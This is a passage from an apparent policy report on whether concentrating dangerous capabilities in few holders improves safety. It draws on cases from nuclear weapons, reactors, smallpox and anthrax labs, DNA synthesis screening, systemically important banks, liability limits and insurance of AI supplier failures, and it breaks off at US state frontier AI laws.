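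Waltz and Sagan argued about the number of nuclear states, but much of Sagan's evidence came from one state with a huge arsenal, the United States. The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. A new nuclear state may have worse safety devices, but it has far fewer weapons that could be involved in an accident. The United States and Russia still hold nearly nine tenths of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. If accidents rise with the number of weapons that crews handle, cutting those two arsenals could prevent more accidents than stopping a tenth country from acquiring twenty bombs. The number of nuclear states matters more for deliberate use, because each has a leader who could order it.

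### When utilities sold their reactors

Civilian reactors offer a cleaner test of ownership, because many American reactors changed owners while their basic design and the federal safety regulator stayed the same. For decades, most companies in the industry owned only one or two reactors. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) describes how, from the late 1990s, electricity companies sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers. The three largest owners came to control more than a third of US nuclear capacity.

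The old owners were utilities whose prices the states regulated. The new ones sold electricity in competitive markets, and critics feared they would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were for sale with the change at those that utilities kept:

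effect of sale = (sold reactors after − before) − (kept reactors after − before)

For example, if unsafe events fell from ten to six a year at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of two a year. Subtracting the fall at the other reactors removes improvements across the whole industry. Hausman also allowed for differences in the plants' size and technology.

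She examined unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors were producing more electricity, which might be expected to cause more incidents. The individual estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

Her explanation is that the new owners lost more when a reactor stopped. A regulated utility could usually recover the cost of replacement power from its customers, but an independent producer could not. Davis and Wolfram's figures imply that a typical two-reactor plant would lose about $120,000 in revenue per hour offline. Since accidents lead to shutdowns, the same maintenance could raise both profits and safety.

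Later work makes the improvement less certain. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected what it describes as problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out. It did not cover fires or radiation exposure. Davis and Wolfram found a fall in automatic shutdowns that was also not statistically significant, but their estimate was precise enough to rule out a rise of more than 5 percent. The safest conclusion is that the sales did not make routine safety worse.

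This is not evidence that larger owners are safer, because the reactors moved to bigger companies and into competitive markets at about the same time, and Hausman attributes the result to the markets. Davis and Wolfram compared companies with different numbers of reactors and found that consolidation explained very little of the overall gain in efficiency.

The study also cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year. Across 48 sold reactors over ten years, the chance of at least one would be about 5 percent. If the sales had doubled the risk, that chance would be about 9 percent, and most likely nobody would have seen any difference. Hausman adds that owners have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents because the law limits what they must pay.

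She therefore thinks the result depends on a strict regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which companies founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the institute's inspections affect the premiums that plants pay to the industry's mutual insurer. The institute's influence over its members relied partly on the federal regulator's power to punish them. It once brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

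American policy has since moved away from the conditions Hausman studied. The American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* reports that in May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to reconsider the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". The Energy Department has dropped that principle for its own sites. Workers there could receive up to five times as much radiation as before, according to Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026). Hausman's findings are a poor guide to how profit-seeking owners would behave if commercial plants faced weaker inspection.

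### Smallpox in two laboratories

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Less than a year later, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught the disease and died. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. An official inquiry blamed an air duct, but experts have disputed this, and nobody has established the route.

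A British advisory group visited the Birmingham smallpox laboratory twice and let its work continue, although the facilities fell well short of the required standard. The World Health Organization (WHO) also had concerns and was already pressing laboratories to give up the virus. The Birmingham laboratory was due to close at the end of 1978, and the inquiry found that its head, Henry Bedson, had increased the work to finish in time while telling the WHO that it was declining. Reducing the number of laboratories that held the virus may therefore have temporarily increased the danger.

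In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories had the smallpox virus. By 1984 the WHO had persuaded all but two to destroy or transfer their stocks, which left one authorised repository each in the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia). Nobody has reported a case of smallpox since 1978.

A rough calculation suggests that the smaller number of laboratories could by itself explain the absence of fatal escapes since 1984. Laboratory escapes in Britain caused deaths in 1973 and 1978. If 75 laboratories had the virus throughout the 1970s, the rate was 0.27 percent per laboratory per year. At that rate, 75 laboratories would have had about eight more fatal escapes between 1984 and 2026. Two laboratories would have had an 80 percent chance of none, even with no improvement in safety. The WHO now inspects both repositories regularly, which has probably helped, but the record is too short to show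 it.

The remaining risk is harder to judge. Most countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox by about 1980, so an escape could now do far more damage. The official list of holders may also be incomplete. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom on a US government campus in Maryland.

The Soviet Union, one of the authorised holders of smallpox, was a threat. Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said the country had produced smallpox by the tonne for use in war. The WHO's agreement limited which laboratories could officially keep the virus, but it did not let outsiders see what the Soviet military was doing with it.

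### A leaking drain and a few letters

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out near Pirbright in southern England. The strain no longer circulated among animals, but a government-funded research institute and Merial, a private vaccine maker, both used it at Pirbright. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably escaped from their shared drain, which leaked, and that vehicles had carried contaminated mud towards the farms. The disease reached eight farms and cost farmers and the government around £150 million.

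Britain had deliberately limited work on the virus to very few sites, but the institute and Merial shared a drain, which exposed both to the same failure. Merial also grew far more of the virus than the institute did, so a leak could release more of it. The people responsible for the site had known for years that the drains needed repair but had not settled who would pay. The ministry that licensed and inspected the site was also a major customer of the institute, a conflict of interest that a later review recommended ending.

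The small number of holders did help officials find the source sooner. Scientists identified the strain within days and knew almost at once where it must have come from. The search would have taken longer if hundreds of laboratories had used the strain.

In 2001 someone deliberately posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, who had helped investigators analyse the spores. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but could not prove it.

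If the FBI was right, an authorised person had control of the spores until he posted them. The number of laboratories mattered less than the number of people who could take material from them. Closing half of the laboratories but moving all their staff to the others would have done little to stop an attack like this. Background checks, a rule against working alone and careful records of each sample would have been more useful.

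### Companies that make DNA to order

Locking up a virus is less effective if people can build it from its published genome. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The firms that sell synthetic DNA are therefore gatekeepers for many pathogens, including some they do not hold.

This possibility drew wide attention in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Three years later, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen customers and the DNA they ordered. The companies estimated that they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity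 Screening Protocol*. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the consortium now has 36 members with about 80 percent of the market, and that membership is still voluntary.

Analysts disagree about how concentrated the DNA synthesis industry is. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) calls the market competitive and fragmented, and concludes that compulsory screening would be unlikely to protect large firms from smaller competitors. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* finds that a few suppliers in a few countries dominate complex gene synthesis. Both could be right, since many more companies can make short, simple pieces of DNA than long, difficult ones.

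IFP estimates that about 80 percent of suppliers must screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, as long as attackers cannot tell which ones do. At that level, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 20 percent chance of avoiding screening, but one who knew which suppliers screened could always avoid it. The consortium's 80 percent measures market share instead, so most small suppliers could be outside it. Its members' names are also public, so attackers could avoid them.

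Suppliers that screen orders may still miss dangerous ones. In 2024 a group led by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 companies had sent it pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, in a test the FBI knew about. Confirming that a company has a screening system is therefore a much weaker check than testing whether the system works.

The American government adopted binding rules on 5 November 2026, which take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how they work:

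- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers.
- The suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding, and their whole institution may face penalties.

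The rules do not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers that sell to both federally and privately funded buyers may screen everyone, but a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI argues that Congress should close this gap. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that sells to American customers to screen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

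Experts also see gaps in what the rules control. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports Esvelt's warning that someone could order shorter pieces from several suppliers. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy covers only new benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the user's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that an approved system has not cleared, but owners do not have to return old ones.

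NTI (2023) warned that benchtop DNA synthesis machines might replace a centralised market, in which a few companies can check most orders, with one in which many users make their own DNA. A concentrated industry is easier to inspect, but this helps only if inspections are carried out.

Concentration may also help the rules spread abroad. American firms have about 55 percent of the world market, according to AEI, and foreign suppliers want American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions on access to the American market could lead companies elsewhere to adopt screening without a treaty. An international technical standard for screening already exists, but countries do not have to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

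### What made the difference in each case

| Case | Holders | Capability | Outside inspection | Most likely reason for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb, 1945–1949 | One government | No other country could match it | None from abroad | A wartime decision that no rival could deter |
| American reactors after their sale | Fewer, larger owners | Same reactors, more output | Strict | Income from staying open, backed by inspection |
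| Smallpox since 1978 | From dozens of laboratories to two | Same virus, less immunity | Weak at first, then regular | Fewer holders |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Two main organisations on one site | Large-scale virus production | By a ministry with a conflict of interest | Poor maintenance and inspection |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Few laboratories, many staff | Concentrated spores | Few checks on individuals | One insider's access |
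| Synthetic DNA | Dozens of companies | Pieces that a skilled user might assemble | Voluntary until the 2026 rules | Too early to judge |

Smallpox is the only case in which the number of holders seems to have mattered most. The laboratories had few reasons to keep the virus once the disease was gone, so the WHO could get nearly all of them to give it up with little loss. For anthrax, the number of people with access mattered more, and for nuclear accidents it was probably the number of weapons, so a policy based only on the number of organisations would leave out both factors.

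The accidents at Pirbright and Birmingham, like the software failures of 2024, are well known because they did visible harm. The table therefore helps explain particular failures but cannot show how often authorised holders fail.

### How far these cases apply to commercial technology

Inspectors can count and weigh fissionable material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a missing quantity of that size raises an alarm. Making the material also takes large plants that are hard to hide. These features helped keep the number of nuclear states to nine. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

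Pathogens are much harder to keep track of than plutonium because they reproduce, and a thief can take a few cells without leaving a noticeable gap. The parameters of an AI model are harder still, since a thief can copy them exactly while the owner keeps the original. The chips used to train these models are more like plutonium, because they are physical objects made in a few factories. But better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb cannot fall nearly as far.

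Most of these holders were also states or state-funded organisations. A government can keep its failures secret and can use a weapon in war, but it does not go bankrupt or race to please shareholders. A private firm usually answers to a regulator. The American reactors are the best guide to how firms behave, but the firms that ran them were inspected unusually strictly and had a product that had hardly changed in decades, whereas an AI developer may replace its main product several times a year.

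Hardly anyone depends on a smallpox repository from day to day, so cutting the number of laboratories that held the virus from 75 to two reduced the chance of an escape without creating a new point of failure. No hospital lost a service, and no business had to find another supplier. A similar cut in the number of medical software suppliers would expose more hospitals to a failure like the one that hit Change Healthcare's customers.

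## Who pays when a very large firm fails: banks, insurers and liability

A failed supplier may owe more than it owns, and its customers, their insurers or taxpayers then bear the rest of the loss. Economists have studied the resulting moral hazard most closely in banking, where governments have often covered such losses.

### How "too big to fail" works

The argument that a bank can be too big to fail has four steps:

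1. The bank's failure would hurt so many depositors, borrowers and other banks that the government would rather rescue it.
2. Lenders expect a rescue, so they charge the bank little for the risk that it will fail.
3. The bank can borrow more cheaply than its smaller rivals, which helps it grow.
4. Because taking risks hardly raises its borrowing costs, the bank takes more of them.

Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of serious trouble in a given year, and its lenders would then lose half their money. They need about 1 percentage point of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they expect the government to protect them nine times out of ten, a tenth of a point is enough. A bank with $1 trillion of debt would save $9 billion a year in interest.

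The expectation of a rescue can encourage risk-taking because shareholders have limited liability, meaning they can lose only what they put in. Suppose a bank's shareholders have $10 billion at stake. A safe strategy earns $2 billion. A risky one has a 90 percent chance of earning $5 billion and a 10 percent chance of losing $40 billion, so it earns $0.5 billion on average. But the shareholders would bear only $10 billion of the loss, so the risky strategy is worth $3.5 billion to them on average. Lenders who expected to bear the other $30 billion would charge $3 billion for the risk, making the safe strategy the better choice for shareholders. Lenders who expected a rescue would not charge for the risk, so shareholders would still do better with the risky strategy.

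A rescue can therefore leave the moral hazard in place even if shareholders lose heavily, as long as the lenders are safe. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international standards agreed by bank supervisors, warns that expecting government support can make trouble more likely.

### Citigroup and Washington Mutual

In November 2008 the American government put $20 billion into Citigroup, the country's largest bank, and guaranteed about $300 billion of its troubled assets. An official inspector later concluded that the main purpose was to show the world that the government would not let Citigroup fail. Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann (2026), in *Survival of the Biggest*, contrast this with Washington Mutual, the sixth-largest bank, which regulators had seized two months earlier and sold to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. JPMorgan took on most of the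 failed bank's debts but not its unsecured bonds, so the holders of those bonds lost money.

Size may not explain the whole difference. By the time officials rescued Citigroup in November, they had seen Washington Mutual's failure frighten lenders to other banks. Citigroup repaid the government, which made a profit, but the rescue still gave lenders a reason to expect the same treatment next time.

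Baron and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger sample of 262 banks whose shares had fallen by at least 90 percent in a banking crisis, using records from 17 rich countries that go back to 1870.

| Outcome | Five largest banks in the country | Next 15 banks |
|---|---|---|
| Government saved the bank from failing | 64% | 13% |
| Bank survived | 78% | 26% |
| No creditor lost money | 90% | 59% |

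Subtracting the rescued banks leaves survival rates of 14 and 13 percent, so the large banks' advantage seems to come almost entirely from rescues. The subtraction is rough, because depositors and managers would have behaved differently if they had expected no help. Depositors reacted less to trouble at large banks. When a large bank's shares fell by 90 percent or more, its deposit growth was about 13 percentage points lower than at large banks whose shares had held up better. The gap among smaller banks was 24 points. Depositors at large banks may have expected a rescue, but large banks may also have more loyal or more varied depositors.

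Big banks may no longer borrow more cheaply than smaller ones. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that they had this advantage during the financial crisis, but that it had since shrunk or reversed.

### Scoring the banks that matter most

Since 2011 regulators have published a list of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy. The Basel Committee scores each bank in five equally weighted categories.

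| Category | What regulators count |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, meaning everything on which the bank could lose money |
| Connections | Money owed to and by other financial firms, and the bank's own securities |
| Replaceability | Payments handled, assets held for clients, share and bond issues arranged, trading volume |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading |
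| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries |

For each measure, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. Regulators then average the scores within each category and across the five categories. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and every further 100 points moves it up to a group that must hold more capital. Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything.

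The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. The extra capital makes failure less likely. If one bank's failure would do four times as much damage as another's, the expected harm from each is equal only when the first bank is a quarter as likely to fail.

The latest list, dated 25 November 2026, has as many banks as the previous year's, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). The names below come partly from 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

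| Group | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Number of banks | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | 0 | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2% | 5 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 1.5% | 7 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
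| 1 | 1% | 16 | Bank of New York Mellon, Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ, Wells Fargo and 12 others |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets with the riskier ones counted more heavily. A bank with $1 trillion of them needs $25 billion of extra capital in group 4 and $10 billion in group 1. Only two banks changed groups in 2026. BNP Paribas moved up, which raises its surcharge to 2 percent, and Mitsubishi UFJ moved down to 1 percent (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). National regulators may set higher surcharges. Six American banks face higher surcharges at home than under the international rules, and the gap is the widest on record, although Federal Reserve reforms could narrow it (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

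Replaceability is the category closest to market power, because it reflects how hard it would be for customers to get the same service elsewhere. It is also the only category whose score is capped. The Basel Committee set the cap at 500 points in 2013, after deciding that the category was affecting the scores of banks dominant in payments, custody and underwriting more than intended. Suppose a bank scores 300 each for size, connections and complexity, 200 for cross-border activity and 1,000 for replaceability. Its average would be 420, putting it in group 3. The cap reduces the average to 320, which moves the bank to group 2 and lowers its capital requirement by half a percentage point.

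*Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the cap spared JPMorgan and Citi higher capital surcharges, JPMorgan for the tenth year running. Banking rules therefore account for the danger of a supplier that customers cannot replace, but only up to the cap, so they understate it for the banks that are hardest to replace.

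Banks on the list published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, must also have enough long-term debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares, so that lenders bear losses before taxpayers do. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), they need plans for winding themselves up and face stricter supervision.

Credit Suisse was on the list of global systemically important banks and had met its capital requirements when depositors fled in March 2023. Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up but instead arranged a takeover by UBS with state support. Holders of about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds lost everything, while its other bondholders lost nothing. The takeover left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two.

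### Are concentrated banking systems more fragile?

The rescue of large banks shows that size can create moral hazard, but large banks may be safer in other ways. They can lend in more places, so a slump in one region does less damage. A bank with less competition earns higher profits, which absorb losses and give its owners more to lose.

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2007), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, tested the overall effect in 69 countries between 1980 and 1997. They measured concentration by the three largest banks' share of bank assets, which averaged 72 percent. They counted 47 systemic crises, defined as those in which, for example, the government froze deposits, nationalised banks on a large scale or spent at least 2 percent of GDP on rescues.

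| Share of the three largest banks | Countries | Countries with a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 17 | 13 |
| 50% to 89% | 35 | 18 |
| 90% or more | 17 | 10 |

These counts, from Beck and colleagues' list of countries, show no steady decline, and the countries differed in many other ways. After allowing for growth, inflation, interest rates, income and other conditions, they found that crises were rarer in more concentrated banking systems. The result held under different definitions of a crisis and measures of concentration.

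Better diversification among banks may explain the link. It disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for the size of the economy, and weakened when they controlled for average bank size. They found no evidence that a few banks are easier to supervise than many. They call this part of the work exploratory because their measures were indirect. If diversification is the reason, the finding may not apply to software. A bank that lends in more regions is less exposed to a slump in any one of them, but a software supplier with customers in more industries can still send all of them the same faulty update.

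A 2005 theory by John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló predicts the opposite. Banks with market power charge higher interest, which may lead borrowers to take more risk. Suppose a company borrows $100 and can choose between a project that returns $115 for certain and one that returns $122 half the time and nothing otherwise. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the company $10 and the risky one $8.50 on average. At 10 percent, the figures are $5 and $6, so the company prefers the risky project and the bank has a one in two chance of losing its money. The higher rate also earns the bank more from borrowers who repay, so the theory does not determine which effect is larger.

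Longer historical records are less favourable to concentration than the 69-country study. In the 2023 version of *Survival of the Biggest*, Baron and colleagues found that crises were no rarer, and their economic damage was worse, in countries where the top five banks held at least half of all bank assets.

In the same data, lending by large banks before crises grew about 4.6 percentage points faster than lending by other banks in the same country if the large banks were dominant there, mostly because they bought other banks, and 3.7 points more slowly if they were not. Large banks also financed less of their business with shareholders' money. This fits the idea that banks take more risk when they are big enough to count on a rescue, but growing quickly by acquisition also makes banks large and dominant.

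The studies disagree partly because they identify crises differently. Beck and colleagues relied mainly on bad loans and government action, while Baron and colleagues looked for sharp falls in bank lending relative to GDP. The choice of measure affects how Canada's record looks. Historians often contrast its few, stable banks with the many small American ones that failed. Few Canadian banks failed in the Great Depression, but Baron and colleagues rank Canada near the bottom of their 17 countries for that period on lost lending and bank shareholders' losses.

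The two findings can also both be true, because Beck and colleagues measured how often crises happened but not how severe they were. If concentration made crises a third less frequent but 50 percent worse, expected harm would stay the same. If it made crises worse without changing their frequency, as Baron and colleagues found, expected harm would rise. However, a country may have concentrated banks partly because it has had severe crises, which complicates Baron and colleagues' result. The years after crises account for about 40 percent of the long-run growth in the top five banks' share.

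### A few banks can still compete

Beck and colleagues found that crises were also rarer where regulations restricted competition less, for instance where it was easier to open a bank. This is compatible with their result on concentration because concentration is not the same as a lack of competition.

A concentrated banking system can still be competitive. A country with three equal-sized banks that each have branches in all 30 of its towns would have a Herfindahl index of 0.33, while a country with 30 equal-sized banks that each serve one town would have an index of about 0.03. Yet only customers in the first country could choose between banks. Competition may even lead to mergers, if efficient banks buy weaker ones. So although this study found concentrated systems safer, it does not support protecting large banks from new rivals.

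The result about regulation is weaker than the one about concentration. The researchers took their data on the rules from a 1999 survey, conducted after the crises they were trying to explain, though they argue that the rules had changed little. They also found that stricter capital requirements did not make crises rarer. But countries had adopted similar international standards by then, which left few differences to study, so this finding is poor evidence against the later surcharges.

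### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

Outside banking, courts usually decide who pays. A company that expects to compensate its victims has a reason to prevent accidents, but only up to the amount it can pay. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

Take a company worth $1 billion whose product has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A safety measure would halve that chance. It would save the public an average of $500 million a year:

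0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million

The company can lose only what it has, so the measure saves the company far less:

0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million

If the measure costs $20 million a year, the company has no financial reason to adopt it, even though the benefit to society would be 25 times the cost. A company worth $100 billion would willingly pay for it, because it would have to cover the whole loss.

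Insurance does not solve this by itself. A policy covering the full $100 billion would cost at least $1 billion a year, as much as the company is worth. Without insurance, the company would lose an average of $10 million a year, so it would be paying mainly to protect other people. Shavell therefore discusses compulsory insurance, minimum assets and direct safety rules as ways to supplement liability.

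On this reasoning, a larger firm should be more careful, which weakens the claim that size is the danger. But a larger firm loses this advantage if the damage it could do grows as fast as its wealth, and the advantage is small for the worst disasters. American agencies value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million, so a catastrophe that killed a million people would do over $10 trillion of harm. Even a company worth $1 trillion could pay less than a tenth of that.

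Large and small firms can both leave other people with their losses. A small firm can do so by going bankrupt without paying the people it harmed. A large firm that many others depend on may instead keep operating with public help, which spares its lenders a loss they would have shared if it had been smaller.

### Hazardous work in small companies

If small firms can escape liability, companies have a reason to leave dangerous work to them. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They compared American industries by their workers' exposure to carcinogens. Cancer may appear decades after exposure, when a small employer may no longer exist.

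One study estimated that efforts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. The estimate depends on separating this motive from the other reasons small firms became more common, which is difficult with industry-level data.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), a later study of Texas oil and gas producers, offers more direct evidence. In 2001 the state began requiring producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee that would cover damage if they went bankrupt. The study found that about 6 percent of producers left the market almost at once. Most of these were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Pollution fell sharply, while production by the largest fifth of companies did not change. In this case, the firms that could not pay for their accidents were the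 more dangerous ones, and making all firms financially responsible for damage shifted the industry towards larger producers.

Some small companies are controlled by large ones. A large firm can put hazardous work into a subsidiary with few assets, and courts seldom make the parent company pay the subsidiary's debts. Control stays concentrated in the parent, but less money is available to victims. An AI developer could do the same with a risky product, so the size of the company named in a lawsuit may be a poor guide to who made the decisions.

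### The cap on nuclear liability

Nuclear power faced the judgment-proof problem from the start. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a small part of a severe reactor accident, and companies were unwilling to risk everything they owned. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability. At first, private insurance covered $60 million per accident and the government promised up to $500 million more.

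Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Payments now come in this order:

1. The reactor's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. If that runs out, the owners of all large American reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion.
3. Above about $16 billion in total, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether and how to compensate the remaining victims.

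The second step gives each owner a stake in the safety of every other owner's reactors, which may help explain why the industry inspects itself so thoroughly. The cap weakens this incentive, because the industry pays nothing for damage above $16 billion.

The liability cap probably matters less for small accidents, in which the owner's losses are larger than the public's claims. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost around $1 billion. An owner that cared only about its own plant would still have had a strong reason to avoid the accident.

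Japan chose unlimited liability, but the result after the 2011 Fukushima accident was similar. In 2016 the government estimated the total cost at more than 20 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, could not pay. It also supplied electricity to the capital, so the government created a fund to help it pay compensation and took control of the company in 2012. An accident on that scale in the United States would use up the industry's pool and leave more than nine tenths of the cost unpaid. The public therefore bears most of the worst losses in both systems, though the law can still change how much the owners lose first.

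### Insuring the customers of one AI supplier

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss each year. It expects claims of $100 million a year, and in almost every year they will be below $130 million. Now suppose the customers all depend on one AI supplier, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that costs every customer $1 million. Average claims are still $100 million a year, but a failure would lead to $10 billion in claims at once, equal to 100 years of premiums if the insurer charged only the average.

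*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers treat AI losses differently depending on their cause. Some explicitly cover a model's false statements or a decline in its accuracy. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so a court might have to decide whether they cover AI losses. Other insurers now exclude AI, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has published exclusions for losses from generative AI.

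Leung and colleagues say that dependence on a few AI models is the only really new problem for insurers, because one supplier's failure could lead many customers to file claims at once. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price a supplier's mistake that affected many companies. The study relied on what insurers said about their coverage in public statements and marketing, so it does not show what they would pay.

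Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from the failure of an upstream model provider, but to offer clearer cover for other AI losses. They think policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share incident data and track how many of their customers use each supplier. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers, so they know the market well but would also gain from its growth.

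When an insurance policy excludes a loss, the customer bears it and may not recover it from the supplier either. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost America's 500 largest companies, apart from Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent. Delta Air Lines said it had lost about half a billion dollars, but CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. A supplier with market power can more easily insist on such a cap.

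Insurance exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A company that must bear the loss itself has more reason to arrange a second supplier. But an insurer that covered the loss could charge more to customers who depended on one dominant provider, and an exclusion removes that price on concentration. Neither arrangement puts direct pressure on the supplier, whose precautions matter most.

For the largest AI losses, Trout and colleagues suggest several other sources of money. One is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which frontier developers could form. It would resemble the nuclear pool but have far fewer members. Five developers would each have to contribute $3.2 billion to raise $16 billion, and a disaster that damaged the whole industry could leave them all short of money when they had to pay. But members would have strong reasons to monitor one another's safety.

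Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes seldom coincide with a stock market crash. A failure at a leading AI supplier might well cause a crash, so investors would probably demand higher interest.

The remaining possibility is a government guarantee. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects and threatened to ground airlines. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that pays part of insurers' losses from very large attacks.

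A guarantee for AI losses would keep cover available, but it could also create the same moral hazard as in banking. The terrorism programme limits this by making each insurer pay a substantial first share of its claims and then a fifth of the rest. This keeps insurers careful about whom they cover, but the same rule for AI would do little to make a supplier careful unless the supplier also had to pay a first share of the losses it caused.

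## Rules that apply because a firm is large or widely depended on

Liability and insurance influence a firm through the money it expects to lose after an accident. Legislators can also impose duties before any accident on the firms that could do the most damage. They must choose a trigger, a fact about a company or its technology that brings the duties into force. Existing laws use computing power, revenue, number of users or number of dependent banks, and each trigger covers a different set of firms.

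### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that apply under almost the same conditions. California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July.

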